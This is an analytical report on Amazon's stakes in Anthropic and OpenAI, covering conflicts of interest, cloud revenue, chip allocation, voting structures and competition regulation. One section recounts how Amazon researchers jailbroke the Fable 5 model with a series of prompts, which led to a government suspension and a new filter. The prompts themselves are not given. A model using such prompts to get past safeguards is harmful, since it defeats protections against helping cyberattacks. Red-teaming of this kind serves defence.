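Amazon would therefore have a strong reason to help a struggling lab. By investing more, it could keep the lab paying its AWS bills and avoid reporting a loss on its stake, at least for a while. That would be a much clearer case of circular financing than anything Amazon has done so far, because the new money would replace revenue from the lab's customers rather than fund the lab until that revenue arrives.

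## Conflicts between Amazon and the two companies it funds

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). All three also rent computing power to Anthropic. Amazon has all five of these relationships with OpenAI too.

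| Amazon's role | How Amazon gains | How a lab could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Investor | The lab's shares rise in value | Amazon also profits if the lab's main rival wins |
| Supplier of computing | The lab pays AWS more | Its costs rise, or another customer gets chips first |
| Distributor | AWS earns money on each sale | AWS can see its prices and recommend another model |
| Customer | Amazon gets better models for its own products | It helps to improve products that compete with its own |
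| Competitor | Customers choose Nova or Alexa+ | It loses those customers |

Amazon's interests as Anthropic's supplier and as its shareholder can conflict. If AWS charged Anthropic an extra dollar for computing, Anthropic's profit would fall by a dollar. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the public offering, so Amazon would lose only about 15 cents as a shareholder. A stake of this size reduces Amazon's incentive to charge Anthropic more but doesn't remove it.

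### Anthropic's sales through its cloud partners

When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company's marketplace, the cloud company bills the customer and passes the money on after deducting fees. EconoTimes reported that about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came this way. The table combines the percentages from the prospectus with the revenue figures from *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026), and adds the third quarter of 2026.

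| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Share through cloud marketplaces | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | $5 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | $124 million |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 47% | $2.2 billion |
| January to September 2026 | $33.3 billion | 44% | $14.6 billion |

The share was 48% in the first nine months of 2025, so Anthropic's direct sales have since grown slightly faster than its sales through partners. The partners still brought in almost seven times as much in nine months as in all of 2025. These figures cover all the cloud marketplaces, so Amazon's part is smaller.

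Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million in fees in 2025, or 16 cents per dollar of sales through them, according to a Reuters calculation that 龙 cited in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. At the same rate, fees for the first nine months of 2026 would exceed $2 billion.

OpenAI has told its investors and employees that Anthropic inflates its revenue by billions of dollars when it counts the full price of sales through its partners' marketplaces. Anthropic replies that it sets the price and provides the service. If Anthropic left out the marketplaces' fees, their share of its revenue would fall from 44% to about 40%, so it would depend heavily on its partners under either method.

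Anthropic also relies on Amazon and Google to pass on customer payments. Customers owed Anthropic $909 million at the end of 2025, and Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of it, up from 42% a year earlier. Anthropic warned that a dispute or delay could hurt its cash flow even where it had a contract with the customer.

In the draft prospectus that Reuters obtained in September, Anthropic presented its cloud partnerships as an advantage because the partners' sales teams reach far more businesses than it could alone. But it also warned that depending on so few partners could create conflicts of interest and make it harder to get computing capacity. It said the cloud companies can see its prices and contract terms, which could influence how they allocate capacity and how hard they promote Claude. Amazon declined to comment on the draft, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症*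 (2026).

Companies list risks broadly in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't evidence that Amazon has done any of this. It is still some evidence that the risk exists, because Anthropic knows the terms of its private contracts with Amazon and evidently didn't think they removed it.

### Who gets the chips when they run short?

Jassy expects AWS to be short of computing capacity through 2027, so some customers will have to wait. The two labs have mostly wanted different chips so far, but they will compete more directly for chips in 2027, when OpenAI starts using Trainium too.

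Amazon's shareholdings give it a reason to favour Anthropic. If extra chips added $100 billion to Anthropic's value, Amazon's shares would gain $14.6 billion, or more if Amazon converted its notes. Amazon would gain only $5 billion to $6 billion from the same increase at OpenAI. But OpenAI has promised AWS more money than Anthropic has and is less certain to be able to pay, so Amazon may want to make sure that OpenAI has enough computing power to keep growing.

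The contracts limit how far Amazon could act on these conflicts. AWS earns nothing on capacity it hasn't delivered, and Anthropic can draw on Amazon's financing only as the capacity arrives. But outsiders can't check whether deliveries are on time, because Anthropic redacted the capacity amounts in the agreement it filed, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

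No public evidence suggests that AWS has favored either lab over the other. Anthropic did buy extra computing capacity on short contracts in the third quarter. Its revenue in the second quarter was nearly 15 times what it had been a year earlier, so unexpected demand is a simpler explanation for these purchases than a failure by its main suppliers to deliver enough.

### What Amazon can learn from each lab

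A cloud company can learn about a lab's plans without reading its files. If Anthropic reserved an unusually large cluster for three months, Amazon could guess that it was about to train a major model and roughly when the model would be ready. Amazon's chip designers at Annapurna Labs learn more, because a lab that wants chips suited to its models has to explain which calculations those models need. AWS also sees which businesses buy Claude through Bedrock and how quickly their use is growing.

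This information would be useful to OpenAI and to the Amazon team building a frontier model. Anthropic has also complained about visible prices. For example, an AWS salesperson who knew what a bank paid for Claude would know the price another model had to beat.

There is no public evidence that Amazon has passed one lab's secrets to the other or used them itself. But such misuse would be hard to detect from outside, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

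OpenAI will probably benefit from Anthropic's work even without any misuse, because Amazon will rent OpenAI the Trainium chips that Anthropic's engineers helped improve. Anthropic presumably accepted this when it agreed to help develop a chip that Amazon rents to others, but it did so before Amazon owned part of OpenAI.

### Nova and Amazon's assistants

Amazon could also use Bedrock to steer customers towards its own Nova models. If a customer spent $100 on Claude through Bedrock, Amazon would keep about $16 at the average fee for 2025. Anthropic spent about 58% of its revenue on computing in the third quarter of 2026, so if it bought all of that from AWS, Amazon would take in another $58. Amazon would then receive at most $74 in total and own part of any profit Anthropic made from the rest. If the customer chose Nova, Amazon would receive the full $100 but would have to pay for developing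 the model.

This gives Amazon some reason to prefer Nova, though less than if it only resold Claude. Competition weakens that reason further, because a customer who thought AWS was pushing an inferior model could buy Claude or GPT from Microsoft instead. The danger of favoritism would be greater if customers let AWS's software choose a model for each request, since they might not notice a small bias.

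It's also impossible to tell which lab's models AWS would rather sell, because the terms of its revenue share with OpenAI are private.

Amazon competes more openly with the labs in assistants, the programs that people use directly. On April 28, AWS launched Amazon Quick, a desktop application with a chatbot that can prepare presentations and arrange meetings, at the same event where it announced that it would sell OpenAI's models. ChatGPT and Claude can do similar work. Quick has a free version, and people can use it without being AWS customers, Oreskovic reported. Garman expected AWS to build only "a handful" of successful applications, but he thought many of them could have higher margins than renting out infrastructure, which gives AWS a good reason to build more.

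OpenAI may help Amazon compete with ChatGPT. In February, OpenAI promised Amazon customised models. If Amazon used one in Alexa+, OpenAI would be paid for improving a rival assistant. OpenAI chose this arrangement, much as Samsung chooses to sell screens to its rival Apple, but Amazon's $50 billion investment may have made it easier to accept.

### Shopping agents

A good shopping agent could hurt Amazon more than another office assistant could. If someone asks ChatGPT to find and buy a kettle, the agent may also choose the shop, and Amazon could lose the sale. Even if Amazon made the sale, the customer might never see the advertisements on its site, and Rijo points out that Amazon's advertising business is one of the largest in the world.

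Jassy discussed these agents with The Information at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, about a month before the OpenAI deal. He expected AI to help Amazon's retail business. Amazon already had its own shopping chatbot and was looking for ways to let other companies' chatbots work on its site. Jassy said the experience "hasn't been great yet" because many shopping tools got prices or product details wrong. He added that any partnership would need the right "value exchange" between agents and retailers.

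Amazon's and OpenAI's interests could conflict over that last condition. A retailer wants to pay little for the customers an agent sends it, while the agent's developer wants a good commission and the freedom to recommend other shops. As a shareholder, Amazon would recover only 5 or 6 cents of each dollar it paid OpenAI in commission, so its stake gives it little reason to accept a higher rate. The public parts of the February agreement don't cover shopping agents, and there is no sign that Amazon has used its investment to restrict them.

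### Microsoft's threat to sue

The most serious public dispute over Amazon's OpenAI deal was with Microsoft. On February 27, the day of the Amazon announcement, Microsoft and OpenAI said their agreement was unchanged. Microsoft kept its share of OpenAI's revenue, Azure's exclusive right to the stateless API, and its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, which it used in Copilot and Bing. According to GeekWire, the two companies also said that partnerships like Amazon's were "always contemplated under our agreements".

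The companies soon disagreed about whether the planned Stateful Runtime Environment counted as an API product. If it did, it had to run on Azure, even though Amazon was helping to build it. If it didn't, Amazon could run it inside Bedrock.

The technology doesn't settle the question. Each time an agent in a stateful service decides what to do next, the service sends the model a prompt containing the relevant parts of the agent's earlier work. On its own, that step looks much like an ordinary stateless request. Microsoft could argue that Amazon was selling the API with memory added. Amazon and OpenAI could reply that customers were buying a complete system for running agents and would never handle the individual requests.

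On March 18, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against Amazon and OpenAI. Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50b Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal* (2026) said the dispute was about whether OpenAI could offer Frontier, its platform for managing agents, through AWS at all. TechSpot said it was mainly about the Stateful Runtime Environment. Frontier was probably the easier product for OpenAI to defend, because it would still run on Azure, with AWS only distributing it.

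"We know our contract," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper, in a passage that Slashdot's *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal* (2026) reproduced. The person said Microsoft would sue if the others breached it, and mocked them for betting on "the creativity of their contractual lawyers". In public, Microsoft was more restrained and repeated that Azure was the exclusive provider of stateless OpenAI APIs, according to Carey (2026), in *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal*. Amazon and OpenAI had said they were building a system that worked around the Microsoft contract, Jackson (2026) wrote in *Could Microsoft sue OpenAI over $50bn AI deal with Amazon?*

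Microsoft's case may have been weaker than the anonymous quotation suggests. *Microsoft Weighs Legal Action as OpenAI Deepens AWS Partnership*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that Microsoft believed the arrangement broke the "spirit, if not the letter" of its agreement, but courts usually give more weight to a contract's wording. A lawsuit would also have hurt OpenAI, one of Microsoft's most valuable investments, so both sides had good reasons to negotiate.

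Microsoft and OpenAI reached a new agreement on April 27, less than six weeks after the report. OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud, which made the distinction between stateless and stateful services irrelevant to Amazon. Microsoft still had a licence to OpenAI's technology and a share of OpenAI's revenue.

The new agreement also cleared the way for Amazon to pay OpenAI the remaining $35 billion, according to 张's summary of the Financial Times report. Until April, Amazon risked investing that money and then losing the right to sell the products it wanted from the deal.

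### Jassy's warning about Fable 5

In June 2026, Amazon's relationship with Anthropic became part of a confrontation between Anthropic and the US government. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

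Amazon researchers found a series of prompts that got Fable 5 to provide information it was supposed to withhold. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) summarises several media reports that Jassy raised concerns about the model with senior officials on Thursday. The Wall Street Journal reported that he spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, among others. GeekWire cited an Axios report that at least five companies contacted the administration on Thursday night and Friday.

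At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order under export control law to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. It had no reliable way to check users' nationalities, so it disabled the models for everyone. The Information first reported Jassy's involvement the next day, under the headline *Amazon's Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*. A source then confirmed his involvement to Reuters.

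Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Jassy had made the calls. A spokesperson said that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that Amazon doesn't share the details, according to Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026). An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, Jassy was at least partly responding to a request. The reports don't establish whether that request prompted Amazon's tests, or whether Amazon told Anthropic about the results first.

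The administration and Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of what happened before the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused. Other officials told Politico they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate. A source close to Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to take down the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Another Anthropic source told Axios that Amodei spoke with the administration after it had told the company the restrictions were coming (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

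They also disagreed about how dangerous the finding was. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had uncovered a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Andrew Morris, founder of the security company GreyNoise Intelligence, told the Journal that Fable had found bugs in at least four programs but that the information was far from dangerous. The government may have had other evidence. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had used the same technique, but couldn't establish why. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with it.

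The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had reviewed the report with Amazon and found that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. It still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

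Anthropic also began drafting a common method with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how serious such findings are. Anthropic proposed scoring each finding on how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. If the companies had already agreed on such a method, Amazon and Anthropic might have settled their disagreement before the government acted.

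For 19 days, Anthropic's customers could not use its best models while OpenAI's stayed on sale. The public record doesn't support the suspicion that Amazon was helping OpenAI at Anthropic's expense. Amazon sold Fable through AWS, so it lost sales too, and its stake in Anthropic was worth far more than its stake in OpenAI. Fable was also publicly available, so Amazon's researchers could have found the problem without confidential information. Amazon has not explained why Jassy raised the matter himself.

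However, Amazon's ties to Anthropic may have made the warning more persuasive. Sacks attributed the discovery to a "highly credible" partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic. Officials might have discounted the same warning from a company that only competed with Anthropic.

### How the labs protect themselves

Neither lab appears to have objected publicly to sharing Amazon as an investor. Both have protected themselves mainly by buying from other suppliers. By October, Anthropic had committed to spend at least $269 billion with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Rijo, including a minimum of $110 billion (about 41%) with AWS. Futurum Group noted that Anthropic also uses capacity in Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, data centres built by Elon Musk's company xAI. OpenAI has committed to spend $250 billion with Microsoft's Azure and $138 billion with AWS, and has contracts with several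 other cloud companies.

Having several suppliers helps a lab if one withholds chips or raises prices, but it does less to keep the lab's plans secret, because each supplier learns something about them. Some alternative suppliers have conflicts like Amazon's. Google owns part of Anthropic, develops the competing Gemini models, and can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. Microsoft owns part of both labs and sells its own assistant.

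Anthropic has found one large supplier that doesn't sell a rival model. Broadcom, which designs chips, leases equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes in place of cash rent. This is expensive because the notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. At that rate, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.43 billion after four years. The Information reported that Anthropic has also held talks with Samsung about manufacturing a chip of its own. Such a chip would eventually make Anthropic less dependent on Trainium, but it would take years to develop.

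Amazon has described few safeguards of its own beyond Garman's promise not to favour AWS's own products. Amazon and OpenAI signed a nondisclosure agreement in 2023, and the unpublished cloud contracts very likely contain confidentiality terms too. But Amazon doesn't appear to have said whether different people manage the two relationships, who decides which lab gets scarce chips, or whether anyone outside the company checks these arrangements. Banks that advise rival companies routinely separate the teams involved and restrict what they can share. Amazon could do the same and tell its customers how the separation works without revealing either lab's secrets.

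## Do the large cloud companies control frontier AI through its funding?

A lab worried about Amazon's conflicts of interest could look for other backers, but most of the companies rich enough to replace Amazon have similar conflicts. Critics conclude that a few technology companies are gaining control of frontier AI by funding it.

Siegler made this case in March 2026, just after both labs had raised money. He estimated that Microsoft, SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia would together own about 46% of OpenAI once they had paid everything they had promised, or 33% without SoftBank. None had a controlling stake, but Siegler thought this was only because one would raise "red flags". Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia also supply much of the labs' computing. Many of the other companies that can train frontier models, such as Google and Meta, are technology giants themselves.

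Amazon's investments in OpenAI and Anthropic show that funding a lab, owning it and controlling it are different things. Amazon provided about 41% of the money in OpenAI's February round and received about 6% of the company. It owns more than twice as large a share of Anthropic but has no vote there on ordinary matters.

### How much of the money came from suppliers?

OpenAI expected more investors to join its $110 billion February round, according to its announcement, *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). The $852 billion valuation in 金融界's *亚马逊500亿美元全额投资OpenAI，持股约5%，OpenAI估值8520亿美元* (2026) suggests that these investors added about $12 billion, bringing the final total to about $122 billion.

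| Investor | Amount | Share of the announced $110 billion | Share of about $122 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion | 45% | 41% |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | 27% | 25% |
| SoftBank | $30 billion | 27% | 25% |
| Others | about $12 billion | | 10% |

Amazon and Nvidia both sell to OpenAI, and together they provided $80 billion, or about 66% of the final total. Nvidia now invests in many of its customers. *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the $58.1 billion was nearly 12 times what Nvidia had invested a year earlier, and almost as much as it spent buying back its own shares. An analyst called Nvidia "double exposed" to a slowdown, presumably because it would lose sales while its investments fell in value, a risk Amazon shares.

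Anthropic has relied less on its suppliers for funding. Amazon and Google had invested about $41 billion before the public offering, according to Lichtenberg. That is 29% of the $141 billion Anthropic had raised by then. The suppliers' share would be about 40% if Microsoft and Nvidia had also paid the full $15 billion they committed in late 2025.

### Who owns the two labs?

The table gives the latest available figure for each company. The figures for Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic come from the final prospectus. The others are estimates or press reports, because OpenAI is still private and the figures for Microsoft's and Nvidia's stakes in Anthropic predate the offering.

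| Company | Stake in OpenAI | Date and source | Stake in Anthropic | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5% to 6% | July 2026, Financial Times via Insider Monkey; March 2026, Siegler | 14.6% | November 2026, Lichtenberg |
| Google | None reported | | 13.4% | November 2026, Lichtenberg |
| Microsoft | About 23% | March 2026, Siegler | About 1.3% before the offering | March 2026, Siegler |
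| Nvidia | About 4% | March 2026, Siegler | About 2.6% before the offering | March 2026, Siegler |

The four companies own roughly a third of each lab. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI has fallen from 27% in October 2025 to 23% because OpenAI has since issued new shares to other investors.

On November 18, the day before trading began, EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had projected slightly larger stakes in its preliminary filing, 14.7% for Amazon and 13.7% for Google. Anthropic then sold more shares than planned and at a higher price. The higher price reduced Google's stake in particular, because Google had agreed to invest about $10 billion rather than buy a fixed number of shares. It received about 120 million shares at $83 each, instead of about 135 million at the expected $74.

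Google bought its shares in a $26 billion private placement, a sale to chosen investors alongside the public offering. Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC also took part. All of them sell chips or computing, or make components for companies that do. The investors other than Google together bought about $16 billion of shares, less than 1.5% of Anthropic, so Microsoft and Nvidia cannot have increased their stakes by much.

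The biggest possible change would come from Amazon's notes, which could lift its stake to 23.6% and reduce Google's to about 12%.

### Who has the votes?

Large shareholders can usually vote for directors, who can replace the chief executive. Anthropic has separated votes from ownership by creating five classes of common stock, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the rights of each class.

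| Class | Who holds it | Claim on Anthropic's value | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Investors in the public offering and others | Yes | One per share |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the total on matters put to stockholders generally |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
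| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Only on certain limited matters |

The founders' company holds a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters, however many other shares exist, so the founders would win even if every other voting shareholder opposed them. They also choose who fills the board seats that the trust doesn't fill.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, chosen for their knowledge of AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust would choose at least four directors on a board of seven. Anthropic created the trust to balance shareholders' interests against the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

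Amazon therefore could not elect any Anthropic directors, even if it converted all its notes into Class N shares. If Amazon sold its shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares would generally become Class A shares and gain votes, but this would dilute only the votes of other Class A shareholders, and the founders would keep their 50.1%.

Anthropic's contracts also limit how much of the company its largest investors own. The exhibits Rijo examined include a 12% limit on Amazon's conversion of its notes, and Google has a similar limit. If Google's $10 billion purchase had taken it over that limit, it would have received fewer shares and put the rest of the money into a note. The limits fit Siegler's suspicion that large investors want to avoid the appearance of control, but Anthropic also has an obvious interest in remaining independent.

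Amazon's Anthropic shares carry no votes, but its OpenAI shares may. Neither company appears to have announced a board seat for Amazon. Even with votes, Amazon would not control OpenAI's board. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors, and Microsoft does not, even though it has owned slightly more of the company than the foundation (Pritchard, 2026, *Who Owns ChatGPT?*). The foundation's shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*).

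### The economics of owning part of two rivals

Economists have studied whether companies compete less when they share an owner. An investor with stakes in two rivals gains little if one takes customers from the other by cutting prices. The investor would prefer both to keep their prices high, but this preference matters only if the investor can influence what the companies do.

In *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000), Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop separated an investor's financial interest in a company from its control over the company's decisions. They assumed that managers try to increase their shareholders' total returns, including returns from other companies, and give more weight to shareholders with more control.

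Their measure extends the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge how concentrated a market is. The HHI is the sum of each company's squared market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and two equal companies score 50² + 50², or 5,000. The modified index (MHHI) adds a term for common ownership:

**MHHI = HHI + Σ sⱼ sₖ × (Σᵢ γᵢⱼ βᵢₖ) ÷ (Σᵢ γᵢⱼ βᵢⱼ)**

The first sum covers every pair of different companies, j and k, and counts each pair in both directions. The other symbols mean:

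- sⱼ and sₖ are the companies' market shares, in percentage points.
- βᵢⱼ is investor i's share of company j's profits, and βᵢₖ its share of company k's.
- γᵢⱼ is investor i's share of control over company j.

The fraction measures how much company j's managers care about a dollar of company k's profit compared with a dollar of company j's. If no investor with any control over company j owns part of company k, the fraction is zero and the common-ownership term disappears.

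Suppose two labs each have half the market. One investor has a right to 20% of both labs' profits, and a separate owner at each lab has the other 80%. If the investor also has 20% of the control of each lab, the top of the fraction is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, and the bottom is 0.04 plus 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.68. Dividing gives 0.0588, so each lab's managers would value a dollar of the rival's profit at about 6 cents. The common-ownership term is 2 × 50 × 50 × 0.0588, or about 294 points.

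The next table keeps the investor's financial stake at 20% and changes only its control.

| Investor's control of each lab | Value managers place on a dollar of the rival's profit | Common-ownership term | MHHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.00 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 50% | $0.20 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| 20% | $0.06 | 294 | 5,294 |
| 10% | $0.03 | 135 | 5,135 |
| 0% | $0.00 | 0 | 5,000 |

An investor with full control would run the two labs like a monopoly, even with only a fifth of the profits, while the stakes of an investor with no control would not affect how the labs compete. US merger guidelines treat an increase of more than 100 points in the ordinary HHI as a warning sign in a highly concentrated market, so even 10% control would be noticeable in this example.

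By this measure, Amazon's non-voting shares do not make Anthropic compete less with OpenAI. Amazon may have some votes at OpenAI, but it has little control because the foundation has power over the board.

The formula also shows a different problem, which exists even if Amazon has no votes. Amazon competes with Anthropic through its own Nova models, and it fully controls how hard it does so. Any profit that Nova takes from Claude comes partly out of Amazon's own stake. If Nova had 5% of the market and Claude had 30%, Amazon's 14.6% stake would add 0.146 × 5 × 30, or about 22 points. The effect is small because Nova is small, but it would grow if Amazon built a successful frontier model.

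Economists still disagree about how much common ownership matters. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu, 2018) compared US airline routes and estimated that shared investors had raised ticket prices by 3% to 7%. *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone, 2022) re-examined the evidence and concluded that the apparent effect came from the airlines' market shares, which are also part of the index, rather than from who owned the airlines. Both studies concern investment funds that mostly owned small voting stakes. Amazon has a larger stake in Anthropic but no vote, and it also supplies the company, so neither result applies directly.

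### Power without votes

The MHHI leaves out most of what makes Amazon important to the labs. If AWS delivered chips to one lab three months before the other, the timing could change which lab had the better model that year, but the MHHI would be the same. The index also excludes Amazon's role in selling the labs' models.

Microsoft's history with OpenAI is the best evidence that a supplier can have great power over a company without controlling its board. OpenAI had to negotiate an end to Microsoft's exclusive rights, and Microsoft would have had much of this power even without OpenAI shares.

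Amazon's known contracts are less restrictive and let both labs buy computing elsewhere and sell their models through other clouds. But Amazon made its later payments to OpenAI depend on their collaboration agreement, and its later payments to Anthropic depend on its own delivery of computing capacity. This gave Amazon influence through the money and capacity it could provide or withhold.

### What regulators have done

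In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, ordered Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. The FTC used its power to study industries, which it can do without suspecting any company of breaking the law.

In a January 2025 report, FTC staff found that the cloud companies had received shares, rights to revenue, and certain rights to be consulted or to control what the labs did (FTC, 2025). The labs had also agreed to spend a large part of the money invested in them on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for other AI developers to get computing power and skilled engineers, make it costly for the labs to change suppliers, and give cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors lacked.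 The staff did not accuse any company of breaking the law, and their report came out more than a year before Amazon's OpenAI deal.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in September 2024 that it could not investigate Amazon's partnership with Anthropic as a merger. Anthropic's UK revenue was below the £70 million threshold, and the companies' combined share of any relevant UK market was below 25%. The CMA therefore did not decide whether the partnership harmed competition.

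The UK has since raised the revenue threshold to £100 million, but Anthropic's revenue has grown far more, reaching $33.3 billion worldwide in the first nine months of 2026. Even 1% of that would be well over the new threshold. If the CMA examined a new Amazon deal, it would still have to find that Amazon had gained "material influence" over Anthropic's policies. This is a lower standard than control, and the CMA can consider commercial ties as well as votes. In November 2024, it decided that Google had not gained such influence over Anthropic.

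The US Justice Department also sought to break up one of these relationships in November 2024, when it asked the court in Google's search monopoly case to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would make it harder to raise money, and evidently preferred keeping an investor with a conflict of interest to losing one suddenly. The department dropped the demand in March 2025.

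When Amazon announced the OpenAI deal, Tom's Hardware expected AWS's exclusive right to distribute Frontier to give regulators "a concrete point of focus". No competition authority appears to have since opened a case about Amazon's two stakes. The FTC began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026, but that investigation concerns possible harm to consumers (Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). On October 26, the day Anthropic filed its prospectus, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives as part of the investigation, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

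Lina Khan, who opened the original inquiry as FTC chair, said in November that the stakes created "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators, Lichtenberg reports. Congress may take more interest in 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, has already written to Dario Amodei about the offering, but her warning was about volatility and risk in the financial system (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*).

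### The case that the labs are becoming more independent

No cloud company is now the sole supplier of computing to either lab. Tom's Hardware noted that OpenAI used Nvidia chips through both Azure and AWS, had promised to buy AMD's chips, and was designing its own with Broadcom. Anthropic's minimum commitment to AWS is about 12% of its total computing commitments, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft together account for about 30% of that total.

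That 30% probably understates Anthropic's dependence on the three companies. Broadcom helps Google design its AI chips, so Anthropic may still rely on Google's technology when it leases equipment from Broadcom. But the figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic has no alternative to the large clouds.

Competition among investors has also strengthened the labs' position. OpenAI used other cloud companies' interest in it to reduce Microsoft's influence, and Amazon paid $50 billion without getting exclusive rights to OpenAI's main models. A single backer could have demanded much more. Critics can reply that the labs still have few investors to choose from, and that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all profit when the labs buy more computing.

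Anthropic has since raised money from outside this group. In November, it sold about 980 million shares for $81.3 billion in the largest public offering on record. Up to 20% of the shares were for individual investors, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. The underwriting banks had an option to buy more shares, and the final total, including the private placement, was about $119.5 billion.

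Public investors supplied about 78% of that total, and chip and cloud companies supplied the other 22%. Amazon and Nvidia alone provided 66% of OpenAI's February round. Public investors also didn't ask Anthropic to buy computing from them or to let them sell its models. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, which could also reduce its reliance on suppliers' money.

### Does public money reduce Anthropic's dependence?

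The offering reduces Anthropic's dependence on Amazon as an investor. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments before the offering and now has about $250 billion. It could meet its existing commitments for some time without drawing the $15 billion still available from Amazon, and it could reject new funding with unattractive conditions.

The money does less to reduce Anthropic's dependence on its suppliers, because the company will spend much of it on computing. If Anthropic spent the $119.5 billion from public investors in proportion to its commitments, about $15 billion would go to AWS and $36 billion to the three large cloud companies together.

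The proceeds are also small compared with Anthropic's spending commitments. They would cover about 20 months of payments at the rate due in the year after September, but only 13% of the total. The commitments rose by another $5.5 billion in the week after the amended filing that Rijo reported on November 3.

Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Stan, but much of that was a one-off charge, so it needs less outside money than the loss suggests. If its revenue continues to cover its computing costs, Anthropic's customers will do more than its shareholders to make it independent of Amazon's money.

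### Can a new lab still compete?

A new lab faces a harder market than Anthropic did in 2021. AWS is already short of capacity, and the lab has to compete for chips with others that have reserved gigawatts for years ahead. Few startups could promise $22 billion or more per gigawatt, as Anthropic did, without backing from a supplier.

Amazon has mixed incentives to help a promising new lab. The lab would be another AWS customer, and its models would give other customers another reason to use Bedrock. But if it took customers from Anthropic, Amazon's shares in Anthropic would lose value. Amazon did not have this reason to worry about a new lab's success before it invested in the leading labs.

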